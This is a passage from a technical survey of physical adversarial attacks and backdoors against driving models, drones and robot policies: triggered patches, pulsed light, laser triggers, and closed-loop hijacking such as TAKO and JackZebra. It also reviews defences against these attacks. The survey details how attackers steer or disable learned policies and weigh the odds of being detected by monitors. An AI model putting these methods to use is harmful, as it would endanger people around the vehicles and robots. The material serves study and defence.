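| SwitchPatch | Hiding 91–96%, false result 75–92% | Hiding 96–99%, false result 59–69% | Hiding 75–88%, false result 46–72% (by distance, 18 km/h) |

Hiding a sign from the detector is easier than causing a chosen error in nearly every outdoor test. A blur, a stripe or a coloured light damages the image of the sign, which helps to hide it, but the detector reports a false object only if it finds particular features in the damaged image.

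### Images that appear only briefly

An attacker can use light instead of a printed patch, and nothing remains on the sign when the light goes off. A projector can show optimised patterns as well as imitations of real objects like those that fooled the Mobileye system. Jiang and colleagues describe two earlier methods that use light. SLAP projects an optimised pattern onto an object, and AdvLB uses a laser beam as the disturbance.

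Ambient light limits all these methods. A projector can only add light to a surface, so it can't darken a sunlit white sign, and the pattern's contrast falls as the daylight gets stronger. Jiang and colleagues found that their coloured light was weaker in the daytime for the same reason.

### Pulsed light against HDR cameras

*Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack called FLASH that uses no pattern. It exploits high dynamic range (HDR) imaging, which helps a camera record bright and dark areas together. Many HDR cameras take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merge them. The merging software assumes that the light stays the same throughout.

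Pulses of light break that assumption. The merged image is

$$I = \mathcal{H}(X_1 + Q_1,\ \ldots,\ X_n + Q_n)$$

where $X_b$ is what exposure $b$ would record without the attack, $Q_b$ is the light that the pulses add to it, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the camera's merging process. A pulse might make a dark street look bright in the long exposure while the short one still records it as dark. The software then has to merge two contradictory images, and the result can be too bright, too dark or low in contrast. The attacker doesn't need to synchronise the pulses exactly with the camera.

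Domeke and colleagues tested seven cameras indoors in dim light, at a distance of 2 metres. Compared with constant light of the same measured brightness, the light pulses darkened half of an iPhone's frames and a third of a Wyze security camera's frames by at least 80%. The images from three of the other HDR cameras mainly became brighter, and those from one lost contrast in some areas.

Some of this darkening may occur simply because a frame taken between two pulses is darker than one taken in constant light. The results from the Wyze camera are better evidence of a fault in HDR merging. Its typical frame was slightly darker under the pulses than with no added light, and it switched on its night lighting in all ten trials with the pulses but in none with constant or irregularly flashing light. HDR merging can't explain every effect, because a camera without HDR lost at least half its brightness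 in 27% of frames.

The researchers also tested OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in a parked car with the light 3 metres in front of it. The area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23% of frames. When an object stood ahead, the system's screen normally showed a blocked path, but under the pulses it showed no path. The researchers compared these results with the light switched off, so ordinary dazzle might have had the same effect. The test also doesn't show what a moving car would do.

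In simulation, the effect fell sharply beyond about 10 metres and was small in daylight, so the attack is mainly a danger at night and at close range. Domeke and colleagues also tested a defence that detects an exposure inconsistent with the others and excludes it from the merged image. It found the corrupted exposure in all 756 simulated cases, with no false alarms, and cut the typical brightness error from 60% to 13%. In every case the attack corrupted only the longest of three exposures, so the defence may do worse when several are affected.

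### Interfering with a robot's sensors

The blur and stripes that activate a patch on a road sign can also disrupt a robot arm without a patch. *Phantom Menace*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026 by Lu, Chen and colleagues (not the team that developed UPA-RFAS), studied eight ways to interfere with the sensors of vision-language-action models. Six affect cameras: dazzling laser light, a projected image, laser stripes, blur from ultrasound, and two kinds of electromagnetic interference that corrupt the image data on its way from the camera. The other two affect the microphone that receives the robot's instructions.

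The team recorded how real cameras responded to some of these signals, used published descriptions for others, and added the effects to images in LIBERO. They then attacked a real two-camera arm whose task was to pick up a block and put it down. The table shows the results for π0, with the simulated rates averaged over the four suites at the strongest setting.

| Interference | Simulated tasks completed | Real tasks completed |
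|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 10 of 10 |
| Dazzling laser | 53% | 0 of 10 |
| Projected image | 91% | 1 of 10 |
| Electromagnetic stripes | 93% | 6 of 10 |
| Electromagnetic shift of the image | 76% | 0 of 10 |
| Laser stripes | 76% | 3 of 10 |
| Ultrasound blur | 61% | 1 of 10 |

For π0, the real results differ from the simulated ones, although Lu and colleagues conclude that the two agree closely. A projected image did almost no harm in simulation but stopped nine of ten real tasks. With camera interference, π0-FAST completed 61% to 84% of simulated tasks at the strongest setting but failed every real trial. The interference may have been stronger in the real trials, and the real policies may have been fragile because they had trained on only an hour of demonstrations of the task. OpenVLA's results were more consistent. Interference greatly reduced its success in simulation and left it with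 no successes on the real arm, but it had completed only five of ten real trials without interference.

The failures included dropped objects, collisions, wrong grasps and erratic movements. An attacker can start and stop the signals at will, and so could in principle make the gripper open while it holds something fragile. Lu and colleagues report no trials that began the interference at a chosen stage of the task, so it is unclear how precisely an attacker could choose the kind of failure.

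If the blur alone makes a robot arm fail, an attacker doesn't need a triggered patch to stop it. A patch could still help if it steered the arm towards a chosen action, or if it worked with a disturbance too weak to cause failure by itself. Weak blur could be such a disturbance, since π0 completed about as many tasks with it as without it in simulation. No one has yet tried any of the three triggered patches on a learned robot policy.

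As a defence, Lu and colleagues retrained the policies on a mixture of clean and disturbed images. OpenVLA's success under medium blur rose from 0.2% to 57% in the Spatial suite and from zero to 67% in Object. The policies' success on clean images fell by about three percentage points. The training included the same six kinds of camera interference as the test, so the gains don't show that the policies would cope with a new kind.

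### Backdoors planted during training

A backdoor also produces an error only when a trigger appears, but the attacker creates the weakness during training. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes the common method, in which the attacker adds a small pattern to some training images and gives them a false label, so the model learns to associate the pattern with that label.

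In *LaserGuider*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a laser spot on a traffic sign as the trigger. They drew artificial spots on a small share of the training images and changed their labels. Models trained on the resulting set recognised ordinary signs about as well as before. On real photographs of signs with a laser spot, the models gave the attacker's label in 90.5% to 95.3% of cases, depending on the spot's colour and shape. The researchers tested sign classifiers on photographs, so the results don't show how long the effect would last as a car approached.

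In both kinds of attack, a light comes on and the model makes an error. To make a triggered patch, the attacker searches for a pattern that exploits a weakness the model already has, without changing the model. A backdoor attacker can choose almost any trigger, but someone has to train the model on the attacker's data. Checking where training data and downloaded models come from can therefore stop a backdoor, but not TPatch, L-HAWK or SwitchPatch.

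### Choosing between switches

| Switch | Delay | Aim and line of sight | Equipment at the scene | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object placed by hand | Seconds | A person must reach the spot | An everyday object | The object, witnesses and any print |
| Sound (TPatch) | About 0.02 s over 6 m | Towards the camera, from close by | A sound source, larger for longer distances | The print and blurred video |
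| Laser stripe (L-HAWK) | Almost none | Onto the lens, with a clear view of it | A laser | The print and a stripe in the video |
| Coloured light (SwitchPatch) | Almost none | Onto a print that doesn't move | A coloured light | The print and the light in the video |
| Projected image | Almost none | Onto a visible surface | A projector | Video only |
| Pulsed light (FLASH) | Almost none | Towards the camera, from close by | A flashing light | Disturbed video only |
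| Laser spot with a backdoor (LaserGuider) | Almost none | Onto the sign | A laser pointer | Video, the altered training data and the model |

The delays in the table are small compared with the time an attacker needs to react. If a person takes a fifth of a second to press a button, a car at 50 km/h travels almost 3 metres in that time. The signal must also last until the camera takes its next image, and a robot that works in action chunks may not use a new image for a second or more.

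A stationary sign is much easier to hit with a light than the lens of a moving car, but the light then affects every car with a view of the sign. Sound or laser light directed at one camera can single out one vehicle, which was the original reason for adding a trigger, but the attacker must get close or aim precisely.

Triggers also make a crash harder to investigate. Someone who finds the print afterwards and shows it to the same model will probably get a normal result, because the trigger is missing. Images from the moment of the error would still show the blur, stripe or coloured light, but a vehicle that saves only its list of detected objects would lose that evidence.

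## Steering a robot by changing the pattern

An attacker with a one-shot trigger has to pick the right moment, because a mistimed error may do no harm. The task is easier for an attacker who can watch the robot and keep changing the pattern. If the robot turns too little or too far, the next pattern can adjust the turn, so the attacker doesn't have to predict when an error will matter. This attack requires several patterns with known effects, a view of where the robot is going and a way to keep a pattern in front of its camera.

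### Why feedback limits drift

Suppose the attacker wants a robot to follow a certain line. Let $e_t$ be its distance from the line at step $t$, $d$ the drift that an imperfect patch adds at each step, and $k$ the share of the error that the attacker's correction removes:

$$e_{t+1} = (1-k)\,e_t + d$$

Without correction ($k = 0$), a drift of 5 cm per step puts the robot 2 metres off the line after 40 steps. If each correction removes a quarter of the current error, the error levels off at $d/k$, or 20 cm. The attacker doesn't need to know the drift in advance, because they can see it from the robot's position.

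Feedback also makes unreliable patches useful. Suppose a patch moves the robot one unit the right way 70% of the time and one unit the wrong way 30% of the time. The average gain is 0.4 units per command, so the robot still arrives, but needs about two and a half times as many commands as with a perfect patch. But if the patch always fails in the same place, the robot can get stuck there.

### Early attempts with light, billboards and screens

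The idea predates patches against learned policies. Some drones hold their position by measuring how the image of the ground shifts between frames. In *Controlling UAVs with Sensor Input Spoofing Attacks*, Davidson, Wu and colleagues (2016) manipulated what the sensor recording those images saw on two consumer drones. Later, a team at Michigan State University used light to make a drone perceive an obstacle that wasn't there. MSUToday (2022) reports that the team could steer the drone from dozens of yards away by moving the false obstacle.

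*Adaptive Adversarial Videos on Roadside Billboards* (Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2019) describes the use of optimised patterns against a network that turned camera images directly into steering and speed. In the simulation, a roadside billboard used its own camera to estimate the position of an approaching car, then showed the image computed for that position. To prepare the images, a program computed one, simulated how the car would respond, computed another for the car's new position, and repeated this until the car followed the chosen path.

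The changing images made a car that was driving straight cross to the wrong side of the road, which a single image had failed to do. But one fixed image was enough to make another car drive straight instead of turning right. Patel and colleagues showed examples but gave no success rates.

In *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chahe, Wang and colleagues (2023) put a screen on a small moving robot car to attack a second car. They sorted the possible positions of the two cars and a traffic sign into groups and computed a patch for each group. During the attack, the screen showed the patch for the current group, and the victim misread a pedestrian sign as a stop sign. They wanted the victim to stop at a junction so that the attacker's car could go first. The patches changed with the victim's position, but only to maintain one false reading, so the attacker couldn't steer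 the victim along a path.

### Patches carried by another drone

A flying carrier gives the attacker a second thing to adjust, the patch's position in the victim's view. In *Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023), Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues studied a small drone that follows a person. Its network estimates the person's position from a camera image, and its controller steers the drone to keep the person in the centre of the view. If a patch makes the network estimate that the person is one metre to the left, the drone flies left.

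Most attacks average over random views of a patch. Hanfeld and colleagues treated the view as something to choose:

$$\min_{p,\;t_1,\ldots,t_K}\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\big\lVert f(A(p, x, t_k)) - q_k \big\rVert$$

Here $q_k$ is one of $K$ false positions that the attacker wants the network to report, and $t_k$ is the place and size at which the patch $p$ should appear to cause that report. As before, $A$ pastes the patch into image $x$ and $f$ is the network. The solution is a pattern and a set of places to show it, which determine where the carrier should fly. On recorded images, one patch worked well for up to about four false positions, but less well for positions where people rarely appeared in the network's training images.

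A follow-up paper, *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues, 2023), added more patterns and real flights. The carrier drone can have a different patch on each side and turn to show the right one. In tests on recorded images, three patches gave clearly better control than one, but five were little better than three. During a flight, a program calculates where each combination of patch and position would send the victim, picks the one that would keep it closest to the path the attacker wants, and moves the carrier to match. This requires the weights of the victim's network and the current positions of both drones.

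The attacker's path in the flights was a curve about a metre from side to side. The victim's average distance from it was:

| In the flight space | Average distance from the attacker's path |
|---|---|
| Person only | 0.57 m |
| Attacking drone only | 0.47 m |
| Person and attacking drone | 0.34 m |

The attacking drone led the victim away from the person for part of the flight, but these figures are weak evidence of precise steering. An error of 0.47 metres is large on a path one metre wide, and only 0.1 metres smaller than with no attack. In the flight with both present, the person drew the victim back during the second half. Hanfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the person's route happened to reduce the measured error. They also report no flight in which the carrier had a blank card, which would have shown how much the pattern contributed. They attribute the large errors to air resistance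 on the printed patches, which kept the carrier slow.

### A few patches as a remote control

Yin, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Test-time Adversarial Takeover*, put a person in the loop. Their attack, TAKO, targets diffusion policies, which, like π0, refine random numbers into an action chunk. The attacker computes four patches in advance, one each for right, left, forward and backward. For command $c$, the program looks for the patch $p_c$ that maximises

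$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{\sigma_c}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} a_{h}(x, p_c)\right]$$

where $a_h$ is the movement along the relevant axis at step $h$ of a chunk of $H$ actions, and $\sigma_c$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the direction. The patch only has to push the average movement the right way, across many different images. An operator then holds down a key to insert the matching patch into the camera images. With no key pressed, the policy receives clean images and returns to its own task at the next chunk.

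The four test tasks were pushing a T-shaped block in a two-dimensional simulation (PushT), delivering a package with a simulated drone (DeliverDrone), crossing a simulated room (SimNav) and driving a real wheeled robot along a corridor (RealNav). Yin and colleagues first tested each patch on 300 still images per task, counting how often it shifted the planned movement in the commanded direction compared with the same image without the patch. A useless patch would score about 50%. The table gives the results for policies that use flow matching, and the share of trials in which an operator steered the robot to a target the attacker chose.

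| Task | Right | Left | Forward | Backward | Human takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 98% | 100% | 99% | 98% | 40 of 40 |
| DeliverDrone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 40 of 40 |
| SimNav | 84% | 76% | 70% | 74% | 40 of 40 |
| RealNav | 99% | 92% | 98% | 100% | 40 of 40 |

SimNav is the most informative case because its patches pushed the wrong way in about a quarter of the images, yet the operators never failed. (The paper's summary gives a SimNav average of 70%, while the four figures above average 76%.) The operators were four researchers who each did ten trials per task, and even a perfect score in 40 trials is compatible with a true success rate of about 91%.

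A separate test on PushT isolated the effect of feedback. With one patch kept on for 150 steps, the robot drifted further and further sideways from the commanded direction. When a person could switch between the same patches, the drift stayed low in all four directions.

Yin and colleagues also tried a more conventional attack, with a patch meant to make the policy act as it would if its goal were somewhere else. It failed in all 160 trials. The PushT policy had learned a single fixed goal and planned nearly the same actions wherever the goal was, so the attack had no useful behavior to reproduce. It might have had a better chance against a policy trained on many goals.

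The robot in the corridor was real, but software inserted the patch into the live camera stream. No printer, screen or lens affected the patch, and it stayed at the same place and size in every image. It covered 25% of the image and shifted each colour value by at most 64 on the scale of 0 to 255, so the policy still received some of the scene beneath it. A printed card would hide that part of the scene completely.

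A real object filling a quarter of the view would also have to be large. For a camera with a 60° field of view, it would have to be 29 cm wide at half a metre and 2.9 metres wide at 5 metres. Smaller patches gave less control. In PushT, a patch covering 11% of the image let the operator steer, but the task was difficult to finish. A patch covering 3% pushed the robot in the intended direction 79% of the time, but too weakly to steer it.

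Someone who can alter a robot's camera stream already has considerable power over the robot. In the corridor test, the robot sent images over a wireless link to a separate computer that ran the policy, and the computer sent movement commands back. An attacker with access to that link might be able to change the commands directly. TAKO matters most where an attacker can reach the images but not the motors, or if a later version works with a screen in the scene. Yin and colleagues list physical patches and attacks without the model's weights as future work.

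The attacked policies were also small and trained for narrow tasks, and the corridor policy was trained on just 30 recorded drives. The robot averaged only about 13 cm per second during those drives, which suggests that the operators had plenty of time to react. It is unclear whether four patches could steer a large vision-language-action model or a much faster machine as well.

### A lead car that redirects the car behind

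JackZebra, the attack in *Beyond Crash*, replaces the human operator with an automatic loop. The attacker's car drives in front of the victim with a screen on its back. A rear-facing camera measures the victim's position, and satellite positioning locates the attacker's own car. A program combines the two to estimate how far the victim is from the attacker's route and in which direction it is heading:

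$$\Delta\phi = -k_1\, l - k_2\, \Delta\theta$$

Here $l$ is the victim's sideways distance from the route, $\Delta\theta$ the difference between its heading and the route's direction, and $\Delta\phi$ the steering correction it needs. The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ set how strongly the program reacts to each error. The screen shows whichever of five patches comes closest to causing that correction. Their effects range from a clear left turn, through straight ahead, to a clear right turn.

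The attacker computes the patches beforehand, using the victim's driving model or a close copy, a map of the area and images of its streets. As in the remedy for adversarial flickering, the program optimises each patch against the small changes that would weaken its effect most. Here those changes are to the background and the other inputs, such as position data. The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's planned route or read its model's output during the drive.

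The simulated tests used 13 ordinary routes. For each route, the researchers created three alternatives that passed through one, two or three intersections and went in a different direction from the original at every intersection. They counted an attack as successful if the victim came within a few metres of the attacker's chosen destination.

| Intersections | SimLingo (a vision-language-action model) | TCP (a smaller driving model) |
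|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| 2 | 12 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| 3 | 10 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Total | 34 of 39 | 34 of 39 |

As with TAKO, the individual commands were less reliable than the overall result. After the patch changed, the victim's steering moved in the intended direction 73% of the time for SimLingo and 78% for TCP. In one example, the victim began to drift left at an intersection because its own route turned left there. The program detected the drift and switched to a patch that steered the car right, and the car went straight.

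The paper reports no runs in which the lead car took the attacker's route with a blank screen. This is a serious gap because a driving model may tend to follow the car ahead. The steering responses suggest that the patches contributed, but they do not show how many of the 34 hijacks would have failed without them.

Simulator crashes caused some of the failures. Others happened when traffic lights or other cars separated the two vehicles, or where the road was too narrow. In another test, on one route under 14 combinations of weather and light, the victim followed the whole route in 11. Heavy rain blurred the screen in two of the other three, and in the third, reflected light from a low sun changed the patch's colours.

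A passenger might not notice from the car's driving that its route had changed. The victim car braked hard less often than when it drove the same routes normally, and it ran no red lights. It committed violations at two of five stop signs by stopping behind the lead car but not stopping again at the line.

The physical test was much more modest, with two small model cars indoors and a phone as the screen. The victim's instruction was always to drive straight, while the attacker's car showed a preset sequence of patches. In the first setting, the victim's average steering angle was 20.5° to the left with the left patch, 5.3° to the left with the straight patch and 13.1° to the right with the right patch, compared with 1.4° to the right without an attack. In the second setting, the steering angle was 10° to the right with the right patch and almost zero with the straight patch.

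These results show that a pattern on a real screen can push a real camera-guided car in a chosen direction. They don't test the hijack itself, because the patches didn't respond to the victim's position, and the victim had no junction to cross or planned turn to abandon.

### One fixed pattern and the victim's own feedback

An attacker who only wants to draw a robot closer may not need to change the pattern. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed a pattern on an umbrella to attack drones that follow a person. These drones keep their distance by keeping the box around the tracked person the same size in the image. If the pattern makes the box shrink, the drone responds as if the person were moving away and flies closer.

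Apparent width is inversely proportional to distance, so if the tracker reports only a fraction $r$ of the true width, a drone that started at distance $Z_0$ stops approaching at a distance of

$$Z = r\,Z_0$$

A pattern that halves the box therefore brings a drone from 10 metres to 5 metres and leaves it there. To bring it closer, the pattern has to shrink the box further as the drone approaches, and Xie and colleagues optimised theirs to do this.

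Xie and colleagues tested the umbrella on a drone they had built, with a tracking model whose weights they had. Every trial brought the drone close enough to capture, crash or attack with short-range methods. The umbrella also affected three commercial drones whose models they couldn't access, and demonstrations ended in captures or crashes. This is stronger physical evidence than exists for TAKO or JackZebra, but the attacker has much less control over the drone. The drone's own controller makes the corrections, which can only bring it towards the umbrella. Xie and colleagues point out that a person being stalked by a drone could use the same method in self-defence.

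### The price of continuous control

Steering lasts only as long as the pattern stays in view. When JackZebra's lead car stops at a red light, it switches off its screen so that the victim car also stops for the light. The victim then goes back to its own plan, so the attacker can lose control at every intersection. Across both driving models, the attack succeeded on 25 of 26 routes with one intersection, but on only 20 of 26 with three. If the chance of keeping control were the same at every intersection, the three-intersection result would imply a chance of about 92% at each one, and a trip with ten intersections would succeed only about 42% of the time.

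Whatever carries the pattern also has to keep up with the robot. A drone with a printed card flies slowly, and another car can pull in between the attacker and the victim. The attacker must react before the robot has moved too far, because a late correction may push it off a path it has already rejoined.

Most of these attacks also depend on the victim's weights. The main exception is the umbrella used against commercial drones. JackZebra's patches worked on two other versions of TCP, where the victim followed between 79% and 100% of each of four routes. Those versions share most of their design with the original, so the test gives little evidence of how the patches would affect a car with an unfamiliar model.

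A longer attack is also more likely to be discovered. Suppose a monitor had a 1% chance of flagging each attacked image, independently of the others. It would raise an alarm in about 3% of attacks that lasted three images and 87% of attacks that lasted 200. At 20 images per second, 200 images take ten seconds, much less time than driving through several intersections.

*Do Adaptive Active Attacks Pose Greater Risk Than Static Attacks?* (Drenkow, Lennon and colleagues, 2023) examined this trade-off for models that label objects as a camera approaches them. Patterns that changed with the camera's position succeeded over 10% more often than fixed ones overall, and up to 15% more often for some objects. The advantage was less clear once the researchers accounted for the chance of detection. A lead car also leaves more evidence than a sticker because the victim's cameras record it for the whole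 journey.

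## Detection, recovery and other defences

A defence can remove a patch completely and still act too late, because the policy has to continue from wherever the wrong actions have left the arm and the objects around it. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, measured how fast a simulated robot arm loses the ability to recover. After about two seconds of disturbed movement, it could finish only about a third of its long tasks. That gives a rough deadline for any defence that has to detect the patch before it can act.

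### How long a robot can recover

The team ran OpenVLA-OFT in LIBERO with an EDPA patch, which disturbs image features, pasted into both camera views. They counted time from the onset of the attack, when the patch began to change the policy's actions more than a random patch normally does. At the end of certain 0.4-second action chunks, they saved the simulation state. They then removed the patch and let the same policy continue for its remaining steps.

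LIBERO's standard snapshot leaves out some of the data needed to restore a run exactly: the gripper's internal command, the camera image at that moment, and some settings that determine where fixtures stand and how the simulator draws them. Without these, a restored run could begin with a different action, and pixels could differ by as much as 198 on a 0 to 255 scale. After the team added the missing data, a restored run repeated every action of the original and ended the same way.

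A patch might lower the success rate only because it hides part of the scene, or because any error of the same size would disturb the arm just as much. Wu and colleagues therefore compared the patch with three controls. The first was a patch of random colours. In the other two, the policy received clean images, but the researchers added random errors to its actions, as large as those the patch had caused. The errors changed direction at every chunk in one control and kept the same direction throughout in the other, because a patch tends to push the arm in a similar direction from one chunk to the next.

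The following table gives the share of LIBERO-Long tasks that the arm completed after each disturbance ended.

| Time since onset | EDPA patch | Errors in one direction | Errors in changing directions | Random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 92.2% | 97.4% | 94.8% |
| 1 chunk (0.4 s) | 70.7% | 96.0% | 97.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 chunks (0.8 s) | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| 5 chunks (2 s) | 36.2% | 87.0% | 89.9% | 95.7% |

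With no disturbance, the arm completed all these tasks, so lack of time alone can't explain the failures. After five chunks, the gap between the patch and errors in one direction was 51 percentage points (95% confidence interval 38 to 62). In LIBERO-Goal, recovery after the patch fell from 97% at onset to 39% after five chunks. The decline there began later, probably because the patch usually took effect around step 10, before the arm had done much in the scene.

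Wu and colleagues don't know why the patch leaves the robot in worse positions than equally large random errors. The reason may be that random errors are spread over all seven numbers of an action, while the patch mainly affects those that matter most to the task. The damage was rarely permanent. No object left the workspace, and every failed run ended because it ran out of steps, so some might have succeeded with more time.

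The older OpenVLA did much worse: five chunks after onset, it recovered in only one of 33 runs (3%), compared with 42% after a random patch. Both policies share the same underlying model, and the study used simulation and a single family of patches. The two-second figure is therefore a guide for this kind of arm and attack, and a faster machine could have much less time.

### Training a policy to recover

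Wu and colleagues also trained a policy to recover while the patch was still in view. They collected states from which the original policy could finish the task if the patch disappeared but not if it stayed. They then trained a small set of extra weights to map the patched image to the action the original policy would choose from a clean one. In the tests, they activated these weights one or five chunks after onset, using patches not used in training.

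With a patch present, 7.7% of runs on LIBERO-Long succeeded without the extra weights, 47.4% when the weights were switched on after one chunk, and 20.5% when they were switched on after five. On LIBERO-Goal, the figures were 21.4%, 88.1% and 39.3%. Success without a patch hardly changed. Ordinary adversarial training, which pastes patches onto images from normal demonstrations, worked about as well, reaching 48.7% and 21.8% on LIBERO-Long at the same delays. The special training states brought no clear benefit, and the delay mattered far more than the choice of training method.

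The researchers imposed this delay on purpose. Since the extra weights barely reduce clean performance, an operator could leave them on permanently. The result is mainly a warning about defences that must detect a patch before they can respond.

### Masks that cover every possible position

PatchCleanser, a 2022 method for image classifiers, does not need to find the patch. It moves a mask across the image and compares the labels the classifier gives for each position. The mask positions overlap so that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever it is. If the patch is at most $P$ pixels wide and the mask is $M$ pixels wide, neighbouring positions can be at most $M - P + 1$ pixels apart. For a patch of 38 pixels and a mask of 75, this limit is 38 pixels, so 25 positions are enough for an image of 224 × 224.

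Two labels either match or differ, but a robot's actions are numbers that shift slightly with every mask. Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, a paper whose first author also led the work on UPA-RFAS, adapted the method to allow for this. The policy computes an action chunk $A_i$ with mask $i$ in place. It then adds each of the masks $j$ in turn and computes a new chunk $A_{ij}$. The robot carries out $A_i$ if

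$$d(A_{ij}, A_i) \leq \tau\, Q_{ij} \quad \text{for every } j$$

Here $d$ is the average difference between two chunks, $Q_{ij}$ is a difference that 95% of clean cases don't exceed for that pair of masks, and $\tau$ is a tolerance. One of the added masks must have hidden the patch completely, so the robot's action is close to one that the patch could not have influenced.

This guarantee holds against any pattern, even one made by an attacker who knows the defence, but only while the patch fits within the size limit. Lu and colleagues tested one limit of 38 pixels, a width that a 10 cm print can reach half a metre from the camera. The guarantee also covers only the robot's action, not whether the task succeeds, because two masks may hide the cup as well as the patch.

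In simulation, policies with this defence completed 84% to 94% of tasks under patch attack, and 62% to 94% while also passing the test at every decision. A real arm running π0.5 succeeded in nine of ten trials without a patch, four of ten with the patch, and six of ten with both the patch and the defence. Only three of those six successes passed the test throughout. With so few trials, the difference between four and six successes could be due to chance.

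The method needs a lot of computing. With 25 masks, the policy must run at least 27 times per decision, and more than 600 times in the worst case. The researchers set the tolerance so that up to half of clean runs could fail the test at some point, which makes a failed test poor evidence of an attack. After a failed test, the robot carries on with the best action it has found, without a guarantee.

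### Finding the patch and treating it

Other methods look for the patch and change only that part of the image. Jedi searches for regions with high entropy, where the pixel values are unusually hard to predict, and fills them in from their surroundings. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) tested how well Jedi separates attacked robot images from clean ones. The score is the chance that a random attacked image looks more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. Against seven kinds of optimised patch on OpenVLA, Jedi scored between 0.93 and 0.98.

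The detector scored 0.50 when the team added an unoptimised picture of a second robot arm to the scene. The picture cut OpenVLA's average task success from 68% to 4%, which fits the earlier observation that many optimised patches resemble parts of an arm. A detector that looks for strange textures can therefore miss an image that does as much damage as an optimised patch.

*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy's own attention to find the patch. It takes a map of where the vision encoder concentrates its attention and discounts the arm and gripper, whose positions it calculates from the joint readings. It treats the strongest remaining spots as possible patches and tries nine treatments on each, such as greying, blurring or filling in from nearby pixels. It favours treatments that reduce both the attention on that spot and the policy's uncertainty about its next action.

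Under the largest-error patch, this method raised OpenVLA's success from zero to 52.9%, compared with 68.8% without any attack. PAD, an older method that needs a separate model to outline the patch, reached 40.8%. With three other kinds of patch, success was between 38% and 55%. The method helped much less on a different policy, NORA, where success rose from 37.1% to 40.1%.

The defence reduced success on long tasks even when there was no attack to counter. With no patch, success on LIBERO-Long fell from 50% to 30%, though with only 20 runs per condition. With a harmless grey square in view, it fell from 53% to 28% with 60 runs per condition, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance.

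Delay is another problem. The average time per step rose from 0.27 to 0.55 seconds, which is still far below PAD's 2.4. But the delay is uneven, because the program makes a full search only every 20 steps and each search takes almost six seconds. A simulator pauses during the search, but people and objects around a real arm keep moving. A patch that appeared just after a search could also act for nearly 20 steps, about two and a half of the chunks in the recovery study. Zhu and colleagues used patches that were present from the start, so their results don't include this delay. They also computed the patches beforehand, without trying to evade the defence.

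Searching more often isn't a simple remedy. When the team searched afresh at every step and kept no memory of earlier treatments, success dropped to 4.2%, apparently because a treatment has to stay in place for a while to be useful.

### Patches that come and go

Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Suppress*, tested patches that appeared either three or ten times during a run. Their defence changes the activity inside the policy and leaves the image as it is. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that separates this activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature became active when the patch was in view. The defence reduces that feature's influence only when a simple classifier detects a patch.

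On π0.5, the classifier caught 82% to 85% of the patched moments and raised a false alarm in less than 1% of clean ones. Task success was 54.4% without a patch, 46.8% when the patch appeared three times and 26.0% when it appeared ten times. The defence raised success to 49.2% with three appearances and 32.4% with ten. On SmolVLA, a smaller policy, the defence raised success against the patch by only about one percentage point, and success without a patch fell from 41.4% to 36.6%. With 500 runs per condition, only the gain from 26.0% to 32.4% is unlikely to be due to chance.

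Perfect detection would help less if the patch appeared more often. When Horiba and colleagues gave the defence the exact times the patch was present, π0.5's success rate with three appearances was 52.2%, close to the 54.4% without a patch. With ten appearances it was 29.2%, so most of the loss remained, probably because weakening one feature doesn't undo everything the patch does. Leaving the defence on all the time cut π0.5's success rate without a patch from 54.4% to 35.2%.

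### Making the policy harder to mislead

A hardened policy needs no alarm, so it loses no time. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* pairs the EDPA attack with extra training for OpenVLA's image encoder. The training makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert E(x) - E_0(x) \rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert E(x \oplus p) - E_0(x) \rVert^2$$

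$E_0$ is the original encoder, $E$ the new one, $x$ a clean image and $x \oplus p$ the same image with a patch. The first half keeps the encoder's output for clean images unchanged, so the rest of the policy needs no retraining. The second half pulls the output for patched images towards the clean one. During training, a program keeps improving the patch and regularly restarts from random colours, so that the encoder doesn't adapt to just one pattern.

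The training reduced the average failure rate under EDPA from 100% to 66%, but the benefit varied widely, and 39% of Spatial tasks and 91% of Long tasks still failed. With the largest-error patch, which the training had not included, 78% of tasks failed. With random patches, the failure rate fell from 47% before the training to 27% afterwards, about the same as with no patch.

*Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, from August 2026, also retrains only the encoder, but it trains the policy's attention on a patched image to match the original policy's attention on the clean image, particularly the attention that feeds directly into the actions. Another loss term preserves the relations between parts of the image that the instruction mentions.

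The paper tests this against its own patch, which pulls the model's attention towards itself and made every task fail when the model had no defence. After the training, the average failure rate was 28.6%, about five percentage points higher than without a patch. With EDPA's defence, 97% of tasks still failed under the same attack. The new method's failure rate on Spatial tasks was 17%, but rose to 87.5% without the attention target, so that target accounts for most of the gain.

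On a real arm, success with the printed patch rose from 23% to 65%, close to the 72% without a patch. EDPA's defence reached 41%. With 100 trials per condition, this is the best physical evidence for any of these defences. The simulated comparison with EDPA's defence is less reliable, because the average results for the older attacks match those in the EDPA paper to the decimal. The team may have copied them instead of rerunning the defence.

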